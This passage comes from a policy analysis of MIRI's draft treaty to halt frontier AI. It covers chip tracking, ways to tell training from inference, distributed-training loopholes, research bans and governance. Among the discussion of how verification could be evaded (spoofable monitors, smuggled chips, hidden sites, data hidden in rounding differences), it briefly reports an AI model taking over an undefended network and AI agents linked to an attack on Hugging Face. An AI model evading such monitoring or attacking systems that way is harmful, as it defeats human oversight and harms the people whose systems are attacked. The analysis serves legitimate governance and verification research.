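That judgement is harder to defend now. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says its systems have begun to automate more of their own development. "Substantial" is vague, and some evidence points the other way. People still choose the experiments at Anthropic, and Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that models there could reliably complete only short research tasks. However, MIRI cannot easily cite that uncertainty as a reason to leave inference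 uncontrolled. It argues for low training limits because nobody knows where the danger begins, and the same reasoning supports controls on inference as soon as models might be able to automate research.

The training limits would slow automated research without stopping it. AI researchers could no longer test their ideas in very large runs, but they could do as many experiments as they liked below 10^22 FLOP. The agreement would make much of that research illegal. To enforce the ban, inspectors would have to distinguish data centres that are answering customers' questions from those whose models are designing better algorithms, even though both are doing inference. Scher and colleagues say this is much harder than detecting a training run, and might become impossible as models improve.

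The evidence that running existing models could cause a catastrophe is weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of an undefended network falls far short of one. But models with published weights are catching up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that one such model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It found the flaws by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

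Models with published weights are harder to control than private ones. Companies keep the weights of their strongest models private and run them in large data centres, where inspectors could require safeguards and check for forbidden uses. Many companies already scan requests for signs that someone is trying to make a biological weapon. But anyone can download gpt-oss-120B and run it on a single H100, although training it took five times the computation the agreement would allow. The cluster rule would not cover groups of up to sixteen such chips. To control how people use published models, governments would have to monitor much smaller machines than the draft covers.

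Some controls on inference are therefore already needed for the models of late 2026, at least in the data centres that run the strongest ones. Small machines may need them too, depending on what developers publish next. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best published model six to seven months behind the best private ones on tests of hacking. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. When MIRI published its draft in November 2025, it imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later. An agreement that took effect in late 2027 would come some months too late to keep such a model out of circulation, and limits on training would not remove the copies people already had.

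## Finding AI chips and checking what they are used for

Governments are unlikely to accept limits on training that they cannot check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) notes that an AI agreement's political prospects can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. MIRI proposes to track AI chips from manufacture to destruction and check what they compute in between.

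Researchers were working on such checks before MIRI wrote its draft. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides ten methods into those a country can use alone, those that need another country to let inspectors in, and those that need an agreement about the hardware itself. In November 2024, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI published the first version of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). According to MIRI's plain-language summary, the paper covers how to locate chips, confirm that they are not doing large-scale training, and certify tests of finished models.

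### New chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process that most AI chips need. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. In a talk that summer, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) speculated that about three factories worldwide make the processors for AI chips, and argued that inspectors could go to all three and track whatever leaves.

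Under the draft agreement, inspectors would monitor AI chips from the manufacture of their processors and memory through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips are installed at a declared site. If inspectors could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. Some of these factories also make phone chips, but inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

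Members could trade chips with each other fairly freely as long as the CTB tracked every sale, but the Executive Council would have to approve each transfer of chip-making machines. Scher and colleagues explain that an AI chip lasts only a few years, whereas a factory can make chips for much longer. Without this rule, a country might join the agreement, build its own supply chain and then leave. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no member could stockpile them.

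Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls like these to be enough for now, because nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips and governments could halt production if tracking failed. But their analysis deals only with technical feasibility. China is developing its own supply chain, and although the locations of its factories are known, other countries could not count the chips they make unless China let inspectors in. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, raises a different problem because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan has not joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an arrangement that includes the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

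### Chips that already exist

Chips that companies have already sold would be much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for large data centres and used only public sources.

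Scher and colleagues argue that old chips can't be ignored, even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips. A hundred thousand of them, they say, are just as useful to a secret project when the rest of the world has fifty million chips as when it has ten million.

The draft treaty asks each country to search its own territory for AI chips while other members check the search. Anyone with a "covered cluster", meaning chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, would have to report it. Officials would compare these reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They could also offer to buy chips, protect whistleblowers, pose as customers on the black market and interview people who install cooling systems. Software updates could make some chips report their location,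 but Scher and colleagues treat this as a supplement because it would not be secure against a determined government.

Other countries would also look for AI chips from outside a country's borders. An H100 chip uses 700 watts, about as much as the average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them needs as much electricity as a city. The dates and training times below come from Scher and colleagues, and most of the descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

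| H100-equivalents in one place | Power needed | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When monitoring should start | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | A very large building with its own substation |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Cooling equipment far too big for the building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 12 days | Day 10 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
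| 100 | About 0.1 MW | 117 days | Day 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | About 0.02 MW | 2 years | Year 2 | Nothing unusual |

Sites with about a thousand chips are the most worrying, because they could be used to break the ban on large training runs in less than two weeks, yet from above they look like many other commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test, it found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. In electricity records, even a 10 MW data centre resembles a cryptocurrency mine or a factory that runs day and night. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has converted one into a data centre.

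Below about 10,000 chips, the search would depend mainly on paperwork and people. That could work well in a country whose government wants it to, because most of the owners are companies that keep accounts and usually obey the law. Scher was less sure it would work for small data centres, and said in his talk that it would be hard for one country to verify another's search.

The draft is also inconsistent about how long the search should take. Article V gives each country 120 days to find all its covered clusters and bring them into declared sites, but the appendix on finding chips allows two years for clusters with between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A country that followed the appendix could be in breach of the agreement for most of that time, and a suspicious rival could easily accuse it of a violation. The appendix is more realistic, so negotiators should probably change the article.

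### Smuggled chips and secret sites

About 4.5 million of the chips in Epoch AI's count have no identified corporate owner. Epoch AI assigns 1.12 million of these to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of them but would still be missing about a million. If 1% of the missing chips were in one place and were as fast as H100s, they could exceed 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

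Some of the missing chips were smuggled into China despite American export controls. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had already entered the country this way. The United States has also been revising its rules for legal sales. In January 2026 it issued a new licensing policy for exporting Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, according to IAPS's *Compute Policy* page.

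Smuggling would cause a different problem under a treaty than it does now. China would be a member, and its police could look for smuggled chips in private hands much more easily than American officials can. But the United States would have to judge whether China had declared all of them, and it could not do this by subtracting the declared number from its own estimate of the total if that estimate ranged from 100,000 to a million. Licensed sales at least leave records that inspectors could use later.

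The hardest case is a government that hides its own chips, because it would run the domestic search and could make sure the search failed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. At the rate in the table, 10,000 chips would need about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of 2026 frontier models. A single hidden site of this size could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

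Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence agencies to make it unlikely that a large site stays hidden. Such a site needs builders, engineers and researchers, any of whom might talk, and a country could request an inspection of a suspicious building. They also want governments to start tracking each other's chips before any agreement exists, so that nobody has to start without knowing where the chips are. In 2025 they thought that large secret government sites probably did not exist yet but might appear as states recognised how much was at stake. That is a good reason to start counting chips early, even for a government that has not decided whether it wants a halt.

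AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that the United States and China could compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips that known projects declare, and use satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution. This should work well for chips made after the accounting begins. For chips already sold, a gap of around a million chips is too large to support the article's claim that the two countries could "confidently measure" how many exist.

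### What happens at a monitored site

Most large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Under the draft, inspectors should be able to reach sites within about 12 hours from an airport with international flights, and the CTB could require a country to use fewer sites if there were too many to monitor. Owners of smaller clusters would usually have to move their chips into a shared building and use them over the internet, much as cloud computing customers already do.

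Each country would give the CTB a register of the chips in its covered clusters, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. Anyone moving a chip would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would still count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, and owners could not sell its parts without permission. Otherwise someone could report a batch as scrap and repair it later.

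Under these rules, inspectors would know where a chip is. To know whether its owner is complying, they must also know what the chip is being used for, because the same chip can run a chatbot in the morning and help train a new model in the afternoon.

### How to tell training from inference

The biggest difference between training a model and using it to answer questions is how much data moves between chips. In a large training run, developers usually make many copies of the model and give each copy different text to learn from. After every step, the copies must share their corrections to the weights so they all stay the same. Copies that are only answering questions don't need to exchange anything.

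*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) works through an example with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of corrections to the weights is about 1.3 terabytes. If a training step takes ten seconds, a group of chips holding one copy of the model must send and receive about 270 gigabytes a second in total. If 72 chips are answering questions instead, and each produces 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token, the group sends out only about 1.4 megabytes a second. Training therefore needs nearly 200,000 times as much communication. The inputs are rough, but the gap would still be wide if the estimate were off by a factor of a hundred.

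Inspectors could use this gap by capping the speed of the connections between groups of chips. A company could keep serving its customers, but a large training run might take a hundred times as long. Scher and Thiergart worked out the theory in 2024, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin, whom Scher supervised, tested it on two machines with two chips each. The machines exchanged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second during training, about 10 kilobytes a second when a model was writing text, and around 700 kilobytes a second when one was making images. A cap of one megabyte a second would have allowed all of this inference and made the training runs impractically slow.

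The experiment was tiny compared with a real data centre, and its monitoring software ran on the machines it was monitoring. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable", so a treaty would need secure equipment that the chips' owner could not control. Some ordinary activities also exceed the cap, such as loading a model onto the chips, which causes a short burst of traffic. Inspectors would have to make an exception for this.

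Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for bandwidth caps. The model makes many attempts at a problem, which is inference, and developers then use the results to adjust its weights. This takes much less communication than the initial training of a new model, so a cap that blocks initial training might not block reinforcement learning. Bandwidth caps may therefore be least effective at enforcing the agreement's limit on further training of existing models, which the 16-chip rule also enforces poorly.

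Other measurements could fill part of the gap. MIRI describes a program by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari that detects training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the data on the chip. Inspectors could combine this with a bandwidth cap, so that anyone disguising a training run would have to hide it from several measurements at once.

### Checking the work itself

A more thorough method is to repeat some of the work. The operator of a data centre would declare every job its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun a random sample on computers they trusted. If the results matched, the declarations would probably be honest.

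Matching answers is difficult because chips round numbers as they calculate, and two machines running the same model may round slightly differently. If inspectors accepted approximate matches, an operator might hide information in the small differences. In 2026 Naci Cankaya showed that most of this variation comes from how a developer sets up its hardware and software. Once inspectors know the setup, they can reproduce a model's output exactly, even on different hardware.

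Rerunning declared jobs doesn't reveal undeclared ones. To detect those, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every wire that carries information into or out of a cluster. The device would calculate a hash of the data, a short code that changes if the data does. Inspectors would keep the codes without seeing the data. Later they could pick a code and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, where a computer would check that the data produced the same code and came from a permitted job.

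The chips could also do some of the checking. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) lists rules that special hardware might enforce, such as a cap on the total FLOP in a training run or a requirement for a current licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that could report how much computation a job used while keeping the rest private. Scher called such mechanisms the "gold standard" in some sense, since they could give detailed reports without an on-site inspector. But a chip's owner may be a government with excellent engineers and plenty of time to tamper with it.

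### What is ready now

Inspectors, cameras and power meters are available today. The draft's last resort could also be used today. If the CTB cannot be confident about what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is reliable, and Koopmanschap and Barten count on it when they judge that known sites can be controlled. It is also expensive, because companies would lose the use of hardware worth billions of dollars. Better ways to check what chips are doing would mainly let more of them keep running.

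Bandwidth caps, wiretaps and repeated calculations exist as prototypes or designs. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres, but it is a working paper that invites other researchers to disagree about what the field should build. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that its three preferred measures might take about a year to put in place: proving what chips and memory are doing, wiping memory frequently, and repeating outputs accurately.

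Secure on-chip mechanisms are further away. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by others that versions able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress since. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* gives a more optimistic estimate, that two years of work might be enough. It adds that "all bets are off" if an agreement starts while AI is improving itself very rapidly, because new algorithms might get around the restrictions. An agreement that began in 2027 would have to rely on people monitoring the chips on site.

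AI Frontiers argues that human inspectors would be enough to check what AI chips are used for. Under its plan for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could question staff and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing. Companies already keep most of these records, so inspectors would only need permission to see them. They could use AI to search for anything suspicious.

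This is the best answer to the claim that an agreement must wait for new technology, and it could catch violations that a bandwidth cap would not reveal. But inspectors with access to records may still fail to spot a problem in them. OpenAI had full access to its own systems in July 2026 and still took more than a week to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Inspectors who relied on a company's monitoring would miss whatever it missed, and the company's employees might also try to mislead them.

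### What nuclear inspection can teach

Supporters of an AI agreement often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear forces while they were still enemies. Under the 1991 START treaty, each side declared where its strategic weapons were, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years to check these declarations. For thirteen years, a related treaty on medium-range missiles let inspectors outside former missile factories weigh, or sometimes x-ray, large vehicles as they left.

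MIRI's draft treaty borrows much of this. Countries would declare their AI chips, keep them in known places, admit inspectors and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Monitoring a chip factory is fairly similar to monitoring the gate of a missile plant.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to counting. START limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, whereas there are already more than 20 million frontier AI chips. A missile is large and needs a base or a submarine, but a rack of chips can go almost anywhere with electricity and cooling. Governments also own their missiles, while private companies own most AI chips and want to use them all day. Finally, a warhead has a fixed purpose, but chips can run different computations from one day to the next, so inspectors can't tell from a count what the chips will be used for.

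Inspection of civilian nuclear power is a closer match, because the IAEA also has to allow the use of a dangerous technology while making sure that nobody misuses it. It watches more than 700 declared facilities, with about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Most of this equipment has an obvious equivalent in a data centre. However, inspectors can use a seal to confirm that uranium is still in its container, but not to find out what software a server is running. There is also no equivalent of a radiation sensor that can detect a hidden training run.

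Nuclear inspection has also had failures that the world survived. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, one such failure under an AI agreement could be catastrophic. The nuclear record shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspection, but not that inspection can stop every determined state.

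### Commercial and military secrets

The missile inspectors could x-ray a truck but could not look inside the factory. Inspectors at an AI company would see much more. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore says that a verification system should not expose proprietary information or make the AI less secure.

AI Frontiers replies that AI companies' secrets are already easy to steal. Employees change jobs and talk about their work, and foreign governments can hack computers or bribe staff, so official inspections would not change much. This is partly right, but giving a rival permanent access to a company's messages and code goes further than an occasional theft. The argument also covers only companies. A government that tolerated leaks from a chatbot developer might still refuse to let foreigners near the computers its intelligence agencies use.

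The draft treaty tries to protect secrets by allowing different rules for different sites. A sensitive military data centre could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, while a former frontier training site would get closer attention. Scher and colleagues concede that other members might see this as unfair. It would also mean the lightest inspection at the sites where a government that wanted to cheat could most easily justify secrecy. Hashes and secure checking facilities could eventually reduce the conflict between secrecy and inspection by letting inspectors confirm facts about data without reading it.

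Leaked secrets could also make the agreement less effective, so privacy matters even to people who don't care about AI companies' profits. An inspector who learned a company's most efficient training methods could take them home, where they would make a small hidden cluster more dangerous.

### Training spread over many small sites

The limit on clusters assumes that large training runs need many chips close together. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warned that this is becoming less true. New methods need less communication between chips, so developers can divide a run among separate sites, which makes it harder to detect and shut down.

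The draft already forbids linking small groups of chips for a prohibited run, wherever the chips are. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the draft's definition of a covered cluster left a "loophole", because an illegal project spread across sites that were each too small to register might not trigger any inspection. MIRI simulated such projects and found that they could reach 10^26 FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware. Most criminals could not afford that, but a government or a large company could.

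In April 2026 MIRI proposed closing the gap with a limit on memory. A group of chips would also count as a covered cluster if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on sixteen H100s, even if its computing speed was below the existing limit. MIRI calculates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites.

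The extra sites matter more than the cost, because a project of that size would need tens of thousands of them, with technicians to set up and maintain them. MIRI argues that the organisers could never be sure that nobody would report the project. Inspectors who found one site might also find evidence that led to others. This argument is persuasive for a training run as large as those behind the best models of 2026, although it rests on a simulation that extrapolates from smaller experiments.

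The argument is less persuasive for a run only slightly above 10^24 FLOP, which would need about a hundredth of the computation and therefore far fewer people to keep the secret. A model of that size trained with 2025 methods would be well behind the frontier. It might not be with much better algorithms, and counting chips or memory cannot stop people from discovering them.

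## The ban on some AI research

Developers improve AI by using more computation and by finding better algorithms, so if governments restricted only one, developers could still make progress with the other. Limits on computation would gradually stop working if people kept finding ways to do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to ban some AI research too, although they call this "controversial and normally a bad idea".

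### How quickly the limits would wear away

The draft relies on a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of ability fell by about two-thirds each year between 2012 and 2023. If training a model with some dangerous ability takes 16 H100s today, the most anyone could keep in one place without inspection, then at that rate it would take about five after one year and less than one after three. Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

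Most newer estimates are higher. Ho's best guess has risen to about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Aaron Scher (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how fast the smallest training run to reach each level of ability had shrunk. The median was 16-fold a year and the weighted average about 60-fold, but Scher's overall guess is 20-fold. By contrast, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a much lower rate when they trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025.

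The table shows what each rate would mean for MIRI's limits. The last column concerns the gap between the largest legal training run and a 10^26 FLOP run, roughly the scale of 2026 frontier models.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until one H100 could replace 16 | Time until 10^24 FLOP could replace 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 6 years | 10 years |
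| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1.2 years | 2 years |
| Scher, overall guess | 20-fold | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

All of these figures are uncertain. Scher's results for individual levels of ability ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests a very noisy method. They also measure how much computing power developers need to match an existing model. Developers can reduce that amount by training a small model on a larger one's answers, but this can't produce an ability that no model has yet. The highest rates therefore probably exaggerate how soon a small cluster could produce something new. Patel and Han's figure may be too low, because they used at most 10^19 FLOP and some improvements help only larger models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*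 cites a range of twofold to sixfold. But MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and even the lowest rate in the table would make its limits ineffective well before then.

An average also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years' progress at the threefold rate. The CTB could lower the limits on a schedule if progress were steady, but a jump like this could make them obsolete with little warning.

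Another worry is that someone might find a way to build AI other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Much more efficient methods are probably possible, since people learn from far less data than current AI does. Scher and colleagues think a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to develop one. If they did, it would hardly matter how well governments tracked AI chips.

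### Whether limits on computation could slow research by themselves

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so limits on computation might also slow the search for better algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI lists 36 improvements used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computation their inventors needed. He concludes that about half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, and that a quarter took hardly any computation. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight much older chips, and all their published experiments together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. MIRI would allow 250 times that much in a single unmonitored training run.

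Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models. The tests on larger models may matter a great deal, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Ho and colleagues had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models. Most of the rest seems to come from a few changes that help more as models grow, above all the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM. In their experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one.

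If most progress works this way, a cap on training runs would slow it, because developers couldn't get the larger gains and a very good idea might look mediocre in a small test. Governments might then need a much narrower research ban than MIRI proposes. But Gundlach and colleagues tested only very small models and had to extrapolate to large ones. MIRI's cap is also about 77 times the computation they treat as typical of notable models in 2023, so developers would still have plenty of room to test ideas at scale.

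### What the agreement would restrict

Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, new methods of making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. The draft restricts efficient chips partly because a data centre that used less electricity would be easier to hide. Scientists could still work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, as long as they did not make AI more capable in general.

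Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the CTB's Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Scientists could continue controlled research, but their governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Members would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The division could change these categories as the field developed, but the Executive Council could veto most changes.

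Under Article IX, each country would have an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations, and provide a secure way to report banned discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighbouring fields, and keep track of where they work. Both countries could place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. Article X would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation, and require members to offer them asylum.

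Inspectors would also check the code used in monitored training runs against a list of approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done banned research.

These measures would work best in countries that cooperated. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that researchers might move to countries that refuse to track them. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres might also keep them out of its secret research programmes, and even if it had none, its rivals could not be sure.

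### Precedents from weapons, codes and biology

The closest legal precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under its "born secret" doctrine, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the start, even if a private citizen works it out, until the government releases it. Nobody knows whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

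Nuclear secrecy also has a safeguard that AI secrecy would lack, because someone who learns how a bomb works still needs uranium or plutonium, whereas a better AI training method reduces the amount of special equipment its user needs. Until 1996, the United States also regulated encryption under the same rules as weapons exports, and over the decades it placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. Scher and colleagues cite these controls as precedents, but the example is mixed, since strong encryption is now on almost every phone.

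Governments can also pay people not to do dangerous work. In 1994 they set up the International Science and Technology Center to give Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful jobs and keep them in touch with colleagues abroad. MIRI suggests similar incentives for AI researchers who lose their jobs because of the agreement. This is one of the draft's more practical ideas, because someone with a good legal job has less reason to join a secret project. It would probably be expensive, given what AI companies pay.

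Scientists sometimes restrict their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to do a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The rest of their field could continue, however, while MIRI wants AI researchers to give up one of their field's main aims.

### Objections to the ban

A ban on teaching and publishing would restrict speech as well as laboratory work. A lecturer could break the law by explaining a new training method to students, and American courts might well object on constitutional grounds. Other scientists would also find it harder to check claims about what AI can do. MIRI suggests that governments start by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Those restrictions would probably slow the field considerably, but they would not remove the constitutional problem.

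The line between general and narrow AI is also vague. The inventors of the transformer were mainly trying to improve machine translation, which Article VIII would probably have treated as a permitted application. They could have reported their discovery afterwards, but only if they had realised its importance. Similarly, a way to train a medical model with a tenth of the usual computation might work just as well for a chatbot. Researchers could ask the CTB for a ruling, and a list of approved methods would settle many ordinary cases. But words such as "materially" and "dramatically" leave the division a lot of discretion over the rest.

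Data may be even harder to regulate than algorithms. Patel and Han found that better data made training 12 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Article VIII doesn't mention data. The CTB could treat a better way of filtering web pages as a better training method, but many companies filter web pages for other reasons. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) says a durable halt would have to address data along with computation and algorithms. MIRI describes that paper as "early work", and this whole part of the proposal is also at an early stage.

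The ban would also limit safety research. Researchers could keep studying existing models, but they could not train more capable ones to see what goes wrong, and they would need an exception to retrain an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP. Some methods are useful only for capable models. Epoch AI suggests that training on human feedback, which helps a model follow instructions, would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very important by GPT-4. A method for controlling a more capable AI might likewise seem useless until someone had such an AI to try it on. MIRI accepts this limit because it considers building more capable AI too dangerous, even to study it.

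Finally, governments cannot make people forget what they already know. Barnett classes progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, and notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on distributed training. This is a better argument for acting early than for having no ban. If efficiency improves tenfold in a year, a year's delay would make a 10^24 limit as permissive as a 10^25 limit is now.

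### When AI does the research

Article IX would be practical only if inspectors had few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, partly by counting the people credited on the companies' models. Perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could plausibly interview most of the 5,000. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Many of these people could do more advanced research with an AI's help.

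AI agents that could do the research would weaken nearly every check in Article IX. Inspectors can't trace an agent's career, and a government doesn't need to recruit agents away from a university, where colleagues might notice. A secret project would also need fewer people, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers. Barnett concedes that restrictions on human researchers would then be "far less effective". Scher and Thiergart had already written in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that people might automate research on algorithms relatively early.

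A small laboratory of this kind might not need a declared data centre. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so they would fit in the memory of thirteen H100s. Someone with a legal cluster of sixteen could run such a model and still have three chips for experiments. With a second cluster elsewhere, they could run experiments as large as those behind half of the improvements in Barnett's 2025 list. The work would still be illegal, but inspectors would have no routine way to find it.

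Today's open models probably couldn't run such a laboratory alone, since people still choose the experiments even at Anthropic. But AI may be able to automate some of the most valuable work sooner than the rest. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's point that an automated researcher could improve training data largely by trying different versions and seeing which produced the best model. That takes less judgement than inventing something like the transformer, and by Patel and Han's measurements, data produced most of the gains.

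A shortage of computing power could still hold back AI agents doing research. If large gains appear only in large models, agents confined to small experiments would miss many of them. Partly for this reason, Ho gives only about a 15% chance that automated research would make AI software 100,000 times more efficient in a year. But a hundredfold gain would be enough for a legal training run to roughly match today's frontier models.

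Inspectors under the draft could still spot an unapproved method in a monitored training run, whether a person or an AI had invented it, but they would not see runs below 10^22 FLOP or runs on hidden chips. To cover those runs, governments would need to control inference even on small clusters, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult. If governments act only after AI can automate research, they will also need a way to check what AI agents are working on, which Article IX does not provide.

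## Who would run the treaty, how it would be enforced and how its powers could be abused

MIRI's draft treaty gives the two countries with the most advanced AI most of the power to update the rules and to decide what to do when a country breaks them.

### The Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council and could later admit others. The Council would set policy and the budget, approve surprise inspections and oversee the CTB. It would act only by consensus, so either country could block a proposal. Each could also veto any CTB decision. Scher and colleagues kept the group small so that it could respond quickly.

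The CTB would do the daily work through seven divisions. One would track chips from the factory, and another would check what they compute. The other five would handle restricted research, intelligence from members, tests of new models, finance and law. The Council would appoint a Director-General to run the CTB for four years, and could reappoint that person once or remove them early.

The Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if delay posed a security risk. Suppose someone published a method that allowed the same training with a tenth of the computing power. The Director-General could cut the Strict Threshold to 10^23 FLOP the same day, but the cut would lapse after 30 days unless both Council members approved it. The draft does not make clear whether one member could veto the cut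 sooner, or whether the Director-General could extend it for another 30 days.

Bigger changes would need an amendment, which would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it. Other members could suggest amendments but not vote on them. Every three years the Council would invite all members to a conference to review how the agreement was working.

Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. The rule would stop either government from raising the limits alone, but also from lowering them alone to keep up with better algorithms. A government that wanted looser rules could often get them by refusing to lower the limits.

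MIRI spread power more widely in the version written for the book. MIRI acknowledged that a centralised agency would require more trust between countries, and the November draft leaves most of the checking to the two leading powers.

| | Book's draft, September 2025 | Agreement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China at first |
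| Most Council decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Approval of surprise inspections | Majority | Consensus |
| Role of other members | One vote each in a yearly conference that sets policy | An invitation to a review every three years |
| Who pays the regular budget | All members | Council members |

### From a suspicion to a finding

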